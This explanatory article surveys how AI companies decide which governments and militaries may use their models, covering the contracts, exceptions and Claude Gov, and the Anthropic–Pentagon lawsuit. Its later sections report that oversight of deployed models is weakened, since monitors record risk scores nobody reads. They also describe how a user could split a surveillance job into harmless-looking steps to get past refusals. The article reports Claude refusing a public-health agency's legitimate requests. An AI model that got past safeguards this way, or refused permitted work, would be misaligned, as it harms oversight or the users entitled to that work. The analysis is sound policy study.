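# How AI Developers Decide Which Governments and Militaries May Use Dangerous Capabilities

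## What is being decided when an AI company chooses its government users?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models sell them to individuals, businesses, universities and public bodies. These models can write software, summarise intelligence reports and find security flaws in computer networks, so the companies set rules for their use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbid ordinary customers from using their products for weapons work, hacking or covert surveillance. Both relax some of these rules for governments they select.

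Suppose a private security firm asks Claude for help breaking into a foreign telephone company's network without the company's permission. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* rules this out, since it bars customers from writing malware and from finding or exploiting flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation. Now suppose the US military wants the same help against the same network. As of January 2026, the terms covering the US Department of Defense (which the US government has called the Department of War since September 2025) permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. The code and the damage could be identical in both cases.

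The ban for private users depends on whether the owner has given permission, so a firm that tests a client's network at the client's request does not violate it. A military does not ask its target for permission, so terms like the Pentagon's in effect accept the state's own legal authority in place of the owner's consent. Much of the argument about government users is about when a company should accept that authority instead of consent, and whether a company is the right body to make that decision.

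### Policies, safeguards and special models

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could cause grave harm if misused, such as offensive hacking or helping to design a weapon. Few such abilities are useful only for harm. Someone who wants to close a security flaw, for example, has to find it first, just as an attacker does. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and that AI safety systems currently lack that context. As a result, they refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the choice facing a developer that can't give different customers different access: release the capability and accept the misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits.

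Companies try to avoid that choice partly through contracts and partly through engineering. A usage policy is a set of published rules that customers agree to follow when using a company's models, and it does not change the models themselves. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help, and they can also hinder customers who follow the policy. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. According to the court's order, Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Some private customers can get similar adjustments through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which alter the safeguards for approved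 applicants.

A government exception is a contract term that lets a chosen government customer do what the usage policy forbids others to do. Anthropic may agree to such terms if it judges the remaining protections adequate. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require customers to get the company's approval before using its services for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose. OpenAI may also lift other bans case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply.

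A government-specific model is one that a company has built or adjusted for state customers. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced one such family, which refuses less often when handling classified material. A company can supply a special model, which changes the responses a customer gets, without granting an exception to what the customer may ask for, and vice versa.

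This means the published documents may not accurately describe what a government customer has. Anthropic, for example, publishes a "constitution" setting out the values it wants Claude to have, including a duty to refuse help with illegitimate concentrations of power. But the company told *Time* that it would not necessarily train the models it supplies to the US military on the same document. The legal scholar Abiri objects to this in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026).

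### Who may buy, for what, and who reads the rule

An AI company that sells to governments has to decide which governments may buy its product, what they may do with it, and who interprets the rules in doubtful cases. A company can be strict on one of these decisions and lax on another, though people often conflate them in public debate.

OpenAI's principles for choosing which states to work with, published in July 2026, treat eligibility only as a threshold for engagement. OpenAI looks at democratic governance, human rights, oversight and the strength of a country's legal framework. It concedes that some important US allies may not fit neatly into a test based on democracy. For those countries, strategic alignment may count, but OpenAI does not want it to be the only basis for the decision.

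After an AI company accepts a government as a customer, it must still decide which uses to permit. When Anthropic announced its first exceptions in June 2024, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, but they were still barred from using it for weapons design or malicious cyber operations. The United States remained an accepted customer, and by January 2026 its permitted uses had grown to include offensive cyber operations under the Pentagon's terms.

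However long that list is, some cases will fall at its edge. For example, a military analyst might have a model search a large body of foreign data and get back detailed information about Americans. Whether this counts as domestic surveillance depends on who gets to decide. In March 2026 OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement to bar the "intentional" domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, observes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the word "intentional" leaves the parties to argue over whether incidental results count. Tillipman sees the main difference between OpenAI and Anthropic in who settles such questions. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI defined similar limits by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets.

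The contract language that OpenAI released lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. Permission for any legal use is known as an "any lawful use" clause, and it is a weak limit because the law may not address a particular use. Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government noted in a University of Oxford comment (2026) that US law does not clearly ban mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in all circumstances.

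Governments also worry about who interprets a company's limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that the company expected the military to call it in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The dispute had already led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. The district court held that designation unlawful in August 2026, and in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation made under a different rule, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

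### Limits on uses and limits on users

A use-based limit forbids an activity whoever the customer is. For example, OpenAI says it will not support a government's mass surveillance of its own population, regardless of the partner. A user-based limit allows or denies access according to who the customer is. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, such as China. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore would be shut out even if it wanted help with a harmless task such as payroll.

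Access controls usually need to cover both uses and users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that a developer write one policy on which uses justify access to a dual-use capability and another on which users it can trust. To assess uses, a developer could review applicants' statements of purpose, much as universities review risky research. To assess users, it could run identity checks like those that governments require of banks to stop money laundering.

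US export law draws the same distinction for physical goods and software. *EAR Part 744*, a set of training slides for exporters by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, lists controls on "end uses", such as making chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world, and on "end users", such as the military-intelligence services of ten named countries. Some rules combine the two. The missile rule restricts exports worldwide for systems that deliver weapons of mass destruction, but exempts the nuclear delivery systems of France and the United Kingdom. That exemption rests on a judgment about the two states, since their warheads are no less destructive than anyone else's.

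A company's ban on hacking starts as a rule about conduct. Once the company exempts a chosen military, whether it allows hacking depends on who is asking.

A company can also have more than one kind of reason for a user-based limit. Anthropic defends its ownership rule partly by pointing out that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, which is a prediction about what will happen to the technology. In the same announcement, it argues that AI companies should ensure the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests", which is a choice of side that someone could reject while accepting the prediction.

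### Why a state is an unusual customer

States claim lawful authority to use force. A company can treat a private person's plan for an armed attack as a crime and refuse to help, but a soldier planning one may be carrying out a legal order. A flat ban on helping with violence would exclude most of what an army does. OpenAI holds that governments should make the hard trade-offs over force and privacy, as long as they are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. It therefore does not rule out offensive military operations as a category.

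Unlike business customers, states can also compel their suppliers. Tillipman explains that the US government can end a contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work, and that under the standard federal rules a contractor who disagrees must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. The government also has stronger powers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. A company's home government can therefore partly rewrite the terms of sale. Anthropic's case against serving Chinese-owned customers rests on the same kind of power, held by the Chinese government.

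People can also dispute whether a government is legitimate at all. A company that sells to a bank can look up the bank's licence, but there is no register for checking whether a government that came to power in a coup or a doubtful election speaks for its country, or whether an elected one has stopped respecting its courts. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) argues that firms should help inform the most consequential decisions about government AI but should not make them alone. Even this modest stance requires OpenAI to decide which governments are accountable and democratic before it can defer to them.

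### Preventing harm or taking sides

A refusal can be harm prevention, which means limiting a use because it causes harm that people of very different politics recognise as harm. It can also be geopolitical value-setting, which means favouring some states over others on a political judgment that reasonable people and states dispute. Companies tend to describe both in the language of safety, so it helps to have a way to tell them apart. The following test is this reference's own working tool and has no standing in law or in any company's policy.

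1. Do people of opposed politics recognise the harm? An American and an Iranian official could both call a deliberately released plague a catastrophe. They would not agree about an American cyberattack on Iran's air defences.
2. Does the rule follow conduct or identity? A rule against building malware looks at what the customer does, and a rule against Chinese ownership at who the customer is.
3. Does the company apply the rule evenly? If it refuses something to a rival state, it should refuse the same thing to an ally in the same circumstances.

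A ban on biological weapons that bound every customer would pass on all three counts. The ownership rule fails the second outright, and the exception for offensive hacking does badly on all three. Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to judge. The company refused to allow mass surveillance *of Americans* in its dealings with the Pentagon. The rule is based on conduct, and people of many political persuasions would recognise the harm, but it protects people according to their nationality. A German or a Brazilian might reasonably ask why the same monitoring is acceptable when aimed at them.

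If a rule fails the test, the company cannot defend it on grounds of safety alone and must also make a political argument for it. The rule may still be right. A user's identity is sometimes the best available evidence of how they will behave, which is why banks exclude known fraudsters without waiting for the next fraud. A company may also have good reasons to take a side.

Evenness is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because companies publish their policies but seldom their contracts. OpenAI released only extracts from its Pentagon agreement, and in March 2026 Tillipman could not even tell from them what type of contract it was.

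## How did AI companies go from banning military use to selling to militaries?

Until January 2024, OpenAI's published rules did not allow military use. Eighteen months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had rewritten its rules for all customers, Anthropic had kept its rules but written exceptions into contracts, and Google had deleted a promise it made after a staff revolt. Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened its free Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors.

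### Google's promise of 2018

Google had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under a Pentagon programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). On 7 June Google published principles that said it would refuse projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Google also chose not to renew the Maven contract, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by the US privacy group EPIC.

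The pledge restricted how the technology could be used, but it did not exclude the Pentagon as a customer. A company that refuses to build weapons can still sell email or payroll software to an army.

### What OpenAI deleted

OpenAI's early rule went further than Google's, at least on paper. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* gives the wording of OpenAI's usage policy before and after the company replaced it on 10 January 2024, and screenshots in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* confirm the wording.

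| | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | Bans "weapons development" | Bans customers from using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | Bans "military and warfare" | No mention |

The new wording kept the ban on weapons and broadened it slightly, since the old text had mentioned only development. It dropped the part that could exclude an army regardless of what the army wanted to do. The new wording allowed an officer to use ChatGPT to process an order for boots, which had arguably been against the old rules.

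OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use in January 2024 was easy to miss. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the update as making the policies "clearer" and giving "more service-specific guidance". *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024), written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, described the update as sorting the existing prohibitions into three lists and did not mention that one had been removed.

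OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first explained the change in wording to The Intercept by saying that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easily grasped. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording* includes a fuller version of this statement. The tools were meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work.

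The second explanation is more informative than the first because it implies that OpenAI wanted to do things the old rule might have forbidden. It is also a fair complaint about the old rule, since few people would call it warfare to repair public software for a military research agency. But OpenAI could have explicitly permitted defensive cybersecurity and kept the rest of the ban. Felix declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use, which suggests that the company wanted to allow more military work than the DARPA project required.

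Critics immediately objected to OpenAI's new policy. Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that it emphasised legality over safety. Khlaaf argued that much of what armies do is lawful, and that language models that are biased or make things up would add to civilian casualties whether or not the operation was legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected the change in wording from "military and warfare" to "weapons" to let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons development in a narrow sense. Suchman thought this distinction disingenuous, since a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, asked how OpenAI meant to enforce such vague language, and pointed to the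 use of AI in targeting civilians in Gaza.

Later events bear out Suchman's prediction. In its July 2026 national security principles, OpenAI states that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process require heightened scrutiny. However, the critics may have overrated the ban that OpenAI gave up. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and the outlet's review of custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform suggested that US military personnel were already using them for paperwork.

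The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Pentagon had identified more than 180 possible uses for generative AI by the time of the change. But Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had said in November 2023 that most commercial systems were too immature to meet the department's ethical principles.

### From intelligence analysis to open models

Anthropic announced the first exceptions to its usage policy on 26 June 2024 (Best of AI, *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, 2024). Its examples were among the least warlike uses in intelligence work. Selected agencies could use Claude to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and get early warning of military activity, "opening a window for diplomacy" to prevent it. The agencies still had to follow the rest of the policy, including its bans on disinformation and censorship. The exceptions covered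 only models at AI Safety Level 2 on Anthropic's own scale of how dangerous a model could be.

Three companies then moved toward military work within a few weeks of one another. On 17 October 2024, Lazzaro reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that OpenAI was courting the national security establishment. A week later, the White House released a national security memorandum on AI, and OpenAI (2024) published a statement of its approach the same day. OpenAI argued that democracies should lead in developing AI and that AI could help them deter adversaries. It said its policy and national security teams would formally review each proposed use. It listed logistics, translation, summarising documents, scientific research and reducing civilian harm as possible uses, and repeated that its policies forbade anyone to use the technology to harm people or develop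 weapons.

Meta followed on 4 November, the date Lockheed Martin (2024) gave for its own collaboration with the company. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to private firms supporting them. The partners included arms manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft faster. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities, which was much closer to combat than anything in OpenAI's October list. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* calls the adapted model Defense Llama.

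*Meta expands Llama AI access to U.S. government and defense partners* reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that British agencies and contractors could also use Llama. It adds that Chinese researchers had recently used Llama 2, an older version, to develop a system for China's military. Meta replied that one outdated American model hardly mattered compared with the amount China was investing in AI. Rules about who may use an open model are hard to enforce. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, but people who have downloaded a model can ignore its terms. Meta's announcement therefore gave permission to US contractors willing to follow the rules, but did much less to keep others from using Llama.

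Also in November, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data analytics company with many government customers. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes the planned uses as reviewing documents, finding patterns in large bodies of data and helping officials make decisions. Anthropic had begun the year's work with intelligence agencies and had added defence agencies as customers by the end of the year.

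### Products made for the state

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov on 28 January 2025. It differed from the business version of ChatGPT mainly in that an agency could install it in its own Microsoft cloud, which made it easier to meet government rules on security and privacy. *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) stated that OpenAI's ordinary usage policies still applied. OpenAI also reported that since 2024, more than 90,000 people in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies had used its products to send 18 million messages. Much of this was civilian work, such as translating state documents in Minnesota, but the Air Force Research Laboratory was also a customer.

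Anthropic launched Claude Gov, a more specialised product, on 5 June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Compared with the commercial models, its models refuse less often over classified material, have a stronger command of languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. Anthropic restricted them to people working in classified environments and said that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them. The suggested uses included strategic planning and operational support, which are very different from the trafficking investigations of a year earlier.

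Between these two launches, on 4 February 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) reported that the deleted section had ruled out weapons, technologies likely to cause harm, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The old text named things Google would not build, so an outsider who learned of a weapons project could say that Google had broken its word. Almost any project could satisfy the new text, which describes how carefully Google will work. EPIC called the replacement vague and objected that it left room for military weapons and surveillance.

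On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" systems, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence. The office's head, Doug Matty, said the technology would serve the department's "warfighting domain" as well as intelligence and office systems. The announcement also listed the platforms on which defence staff could already use commercial models. One was the Maven Smart System, which shares its name with the project that Google's employees had opposed seven years earlier.

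The $200 million was the maximum the Pentagon might pay. Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement", a kind of contract with more negotiable terms than standard federal procurement. The company would build working prototypes, adjust them using the Pentagon's data, and help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

xAI was the odd one out. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported the deal as the company's own announcement, made on the same day as the Pentagon's. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) called xAI perhaps the more surprising choice, because its chatbot, Grok, had recently promoted Nazi ideology. The award shows that a very public failure of a model's safeguards did not disqualify its maker.

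### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's ban on weapons is now broader than it was in 2024. The version that took effect in October 2025 covered "weapons development, procurement, or use", and OpenAI specified that this included conventional arms as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The current policy keeps that wording. But OpenAI has also expanded what it permits the government to do over the same period. Its July 2026 principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, evasion of legal oversight, and high-stakes decisions made without appropriate human judgment. OpenAI applies these limits to its existing Pentagon work, including its 2026 agreement.

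Anthropic's public rules remain stricter than its government contracts. Its current usage policy forbids software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and the section on surveillance also bans battlefield management. Government exceptions can relax these bans, so the bans mostly apply to other customers.

Google (2026) confirmed in an update on its AI responsibility work that the principles it revised in 2025 still guide it. In Clegg's announcement, Meta made the countries that deploy Llama responsible for using it ethically and in line with international law. That is a natural position for a company that gives its model away, and it leaves Meta little to enforce.

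### Why they changed

The dates only partly support the common explanation that AI companies changed their policies under political pressure. By the time Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, OpenAI had dropped its ban, Anthropic had written its exceptions and Meta had opened Llama to military use. The Biden administration did encourage the companies. OpenAI said that the White House memorandum of October 2024 "opens up the potential" for more national security work, but the administration was inviting companies to do this work, not threatening them.

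The case that Trump's return to office influenced AI companies is stronger for decisions made after his inauguration. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google dropped its pledge weeks after Pichai attended the inauguration. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for US government agencies* (2025) presented ChatGPT Gov as a sign of closer ties with the new administration, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attended the inauguration and then joined a $500 billion AI investment pledge at the White House. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish what Google would have done under a different president. Google had also adopted its pledge under pressure from its own employees, so the earlier decision was not obviously more principled.

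OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all justify their decisions by arguing that democracies must not fall behind authoritarian states, and Clegg names China. There is some reason to believe they mean it. Anthropic later held to its limits when the Pentagon threatened to shut it out, which a company interested only in sales is unlikely to have done. But rivalry with China was already well known in 2023, when OpenAI's ban was in force, so this conviction explains why a company might want to help the US government but not why it changed its mind when it did. OpenAI says its approach evolved because of changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the "global threat environment". The change in capabilities is a plausible reason. A company gives up little by refusing a customer who thinks the product isn't ready, and Hicks's remarks suggest that this was roughly the Pentagon's view in 2023.

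Revenue surely mattered too. Nover's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov* described the product as part of a strategy to become a government contractor. But the direct sums were modest for companies of this size. The Intercept put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion in early 2024, and the full $200 million would have been less than 2 per cent of that. The prospect of a larger government market is a better commercial explanation than the first contracts. A prototype can lead to larger orders, and the Pentagon announced in July 2025 that it was working with the government's central purchasing agency to bring AI to the whole federal government.

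The most systematic evidence on whether ethical objections kept AI companies from working with the Pentagon comes from a University of Adelaide doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023). Bowne concluded that the industry saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that contract law and slow, rigid procurement were among the biggest obstacles. Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of varied size, age, location and experience of defence work, asking separately how much ethics mattered to them, whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, and whether they were comfortable with it using their technology for lethal purposes. Bowne then interviewed some of the respondents to find out why they held their views.

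This fits what happened next, but it is weak evidence about the companies in this history. Bowne finished the thesis in February 2023, before any of them had changed course, and studied commercial AI firms in general, few of which build the most capable models. Bowne, who was serving in the US military at the time, drew the interviewees from people who had already agreed to answer a survey about selling to the Pentagon. Firms that refused to sell on ethical grounds had little reason to take part, so even if every interviewee had been willing to sell, this would not show that such refusals are rare. What executives say about their principles in an interview may also differ from what they do when offered a contract.

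Competition explains Meta's case best, since its model was free and would earn no licence fees. Clegg expected a single open standard for AI to emerge, much as Linux and Android had in software, and wanted it to be American. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) similarly interpreted the announcement as using military adoption to argue for open models. Competition may also explain why OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all moved in the autumn of 2024, although the White House memorandum gave all three another reason to do so. Once several companies were willing to sell, each had less reason to refuse on principle, since refusing would no longer keep the technology from the military. By July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four competing developers, so if one declined a particular use, the Pentagon could ask the other three.

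## What does an exception for a government customer change, and can the company enforce its limits?

A government exception changes what a customer may ask a model to do, but the model may still refuse, because changing the contract does not retrain it. Once the customer has the model, the company can enforce the exception's limits only if someone notices when the customer exceeds them. Anthropic cannot check for this on the Pentagon's classified systems, and has told two courts that it cannot see how the military uses Claude.

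### The wording of the exception

When Anthropic announced its first exceptions in June 2024, it offered them to "carefully selected government agencies". Anthropic chose the agencies itself and published neither their names nor its criteria. The only hints in the announcement are that Anthropic put two Claude models on sale in Amazon's marketplace for the US intelligence agencies, and that it wrote of helping "elected governments" serve the people who elect them.

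The exception permitted "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", which civilian customers may not do. Each part of that phrase sets a limit. "Legally authorized" ties the exception to the agency's legal powers, which the agency's lawyers are the first to interpret. "Foreign" excludes domestic spying. "Analysis" covers interpreting information the agency already holds, but not gathering it. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the permission similarly, as covering foreign intelligence that the government has lawfully collected.

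Anthropic alone decides whether the remaining safeguards are adequate. In 2024 it promised to evaluate its government partnerships and their effects regularly, but it did not promise to publish the results, and it did not explain how it would evaluate work it might not be able to observe.

The 2024 exceptions left the bans on weapons and "malicious cyber operations" in place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". The Pentagon could therefore use Claude to gather some intelligence as well as interpret it, though the court did not specify which kinds. Anthropic could argue that it never lifted the ban on malicious hacking, because a lawful military operation is not malicious. But then whether an attack is malicious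 would depend on the attacker's legal authority rather than on the attack itself, and the ban would never have protected anyone from a government with the legal power to hack them.

Much of what the public knows about these terms comes from the lawsuit. The court took its description from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and its list of permitted activities is incomplete. In a statement on 26 February 2026, when the dispute was already in the news, Anthropic listed operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude. A reader of the 2024 announcement alone would not have expected either use.

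### What is left of the safeguards in Claude Gov

According to the district court, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, and the usage policy. Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon has used since March 2025, keeps part of each layer. Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly about three months after the Pentagon began using it.

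| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Refuses less often over classified documents, military operations and threat analysis |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores for prompts, but cannot intervene or affect the model |
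| Usage policy | The published rules | Fewer restrictions, but always with bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The effect of the changes in training is the hardest to judge from outside. Anthropic states that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but models can give different answers to the same test, and Anthropic built this one to answer some requests that the commercial model refuses. Claude Gov may well still refuse others. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the supply-chain-risk designations, notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude's ability to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Such a block works regardless of what the contract permits.

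The real-time safeguards have weakened the most. On the commercial service, Anthropic can detect a customer who is trying to misuse Claude and sometimes stop them. In Claude Gov, the monitor records scores that Anthropic cannot access. The Pentagon might use these scores to check on its own staff, but the court's order does not say whether anyone reads them.

Secrecy is an obvious reason for this design, but it cannot be the only one. *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), a Nextgov/FCW article, cites a person familiar with the product as saying that the models can operate in top-secret environments, and a military will not want its supplier to read the top-secret material it enters into a model. However, the Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and granted it a top-secret facility clearance, and OpenAI says that its own Pentagon system keeps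 cleared staff and company-run monitoring in place.

It is also unclear who can get Claude Gov. Anthropic launched it for classified work only, but the district court describes an August 2025 agreement between Anthropic and the government's central purchasing agency to deliver Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Either Anthropic widened access within two months, or the name "Claude Gov" covers more than one product.

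### The constitution does not cover every model

Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. People might want this protection in a model used by an army, but as Abiri points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic wrote the constitution for "mainline, general-access Claude models" and acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

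Abiri argues that the public cannot rely on the constitution as a check on military use, because Anthropic has not committed itself to applying it there. The evidence is weaker for Abiri's conclusion that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon. The phrase "wouldn't necessarily" in Anthropic's answer to *Time* leaves open the possibility that Claude Gov was trained on most of the constitution, or on a modified version.

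The government had reason to worry that Claude's training might lead it to refuse a lawful order. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit counted constitutional training among the restrictions that Anthropic places on Claude. It quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who explained that this training teaches the model to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Critics of the military might instead worry that Claude Gov no longer has these values. The Pentagon can at least test the model for either problem.

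### Refused prompts at a public-health agency

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which shows why permission and access are separate. The court record does not describe the prompts or establish whether the model's training or a separate safeguard blocked them.

If Anthropic had only signed an exception, the CDC would have had permission for its work, but Claude would still have refused to help with it. Solving the problem required changing either the model the agency was using or the safeguards around it, and this took some time. In an email from contract negotiations with the Pentagon, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved". The emails in that exchange begin on 4 December 2025.

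The model refused the CDC's requests because its safeguards were designed for the general public and made no allowance for a public-health agency's expertise, not because the CDC was untrustworthy. A company that sells only one version of its model will keep running into this problem, which is a good practical argument for government-specific models, even for people who dislike military exceptions.

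The Pentagon's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as one reason the department had lost trust in Anthropic. The district court was unpersuaded, because nothing in the record indicated that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. The appeals court was more receptive to the general complaint. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and it counted this as support for the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company.

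A refusal is a problem for the agency that receives it, even if nobody meant any harm, so the appeals court's concern about reliability was reasonable. But the CDC incident is weak evidence about a military operation, because the model that refused was the commercial one and Anthropic had built Claude Gov to refuse less. Claude Gov may still refuse some requests, and a commander cannot know in advance which ones. The Pentagon's own tests are a better guide to those refusals than a civilian agency's experience with a different version.

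### What Anthropic can do after delivery

The Pentagon at first argued that Anthropic had too much power to enforce its limits. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with the company, warned in an internal memo in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company believed someone had crossed one of its lines. The evidence in the lawsuit suggested that Anthropic had less power than the Pentagon claimed.

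Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test it with prompts that imitate real tasks, comparing its answers with those of earlier models or of people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. If the model passes, it goes into use and does not change. Anthropic cannot then read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. It also cannot send out a small update, as a maker of ordinary software would, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon also tests and may decline to use.

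Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company made the same argument to the appeals court in April, saying it has no "kill switch" and cannot see its technology after deployment. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims about its own product, since the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much control. The claims still deserve a good deal of weight, because the government had good reason to challenge them and highly skilled technical staff to help, yet offered no evidence against them. Its lawyers eventually told the district court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future model before delivering it.

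The same facts also make Anthropic's limits less likely to restrain the military. The district court called the usage policy for the Pentagon "a purely contractual limit". Suppose an official used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans who had attended protests. Claude might refuse if it recognised the task as mass surveillance. But the official could split the job into small steps that would each look harmless, such as matching names to addresses. The monitor might give some of the prompts a high risk score, but Anthropic could not see it. The official would have violated the policy, and Anthropic would probably find out only if a partner, a whistleblower or a journalist revealed it.

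Anthropic's best technical opportunity to impose a limit is before delivery, when it can still train the model to refuse. This works better for some limits than for others. A request for help making a nerve agent looks dangerous from the prompt alone, but Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon depend on facts that a prompt may not contain: whether the people in a dataset are American, and whether a human will approve a strike before it happens. A model that refused every request that could conceivably violate those two limits would be nearly useless for intelligence work, and the Pentagon would presumably discover this in testing and reject the model.

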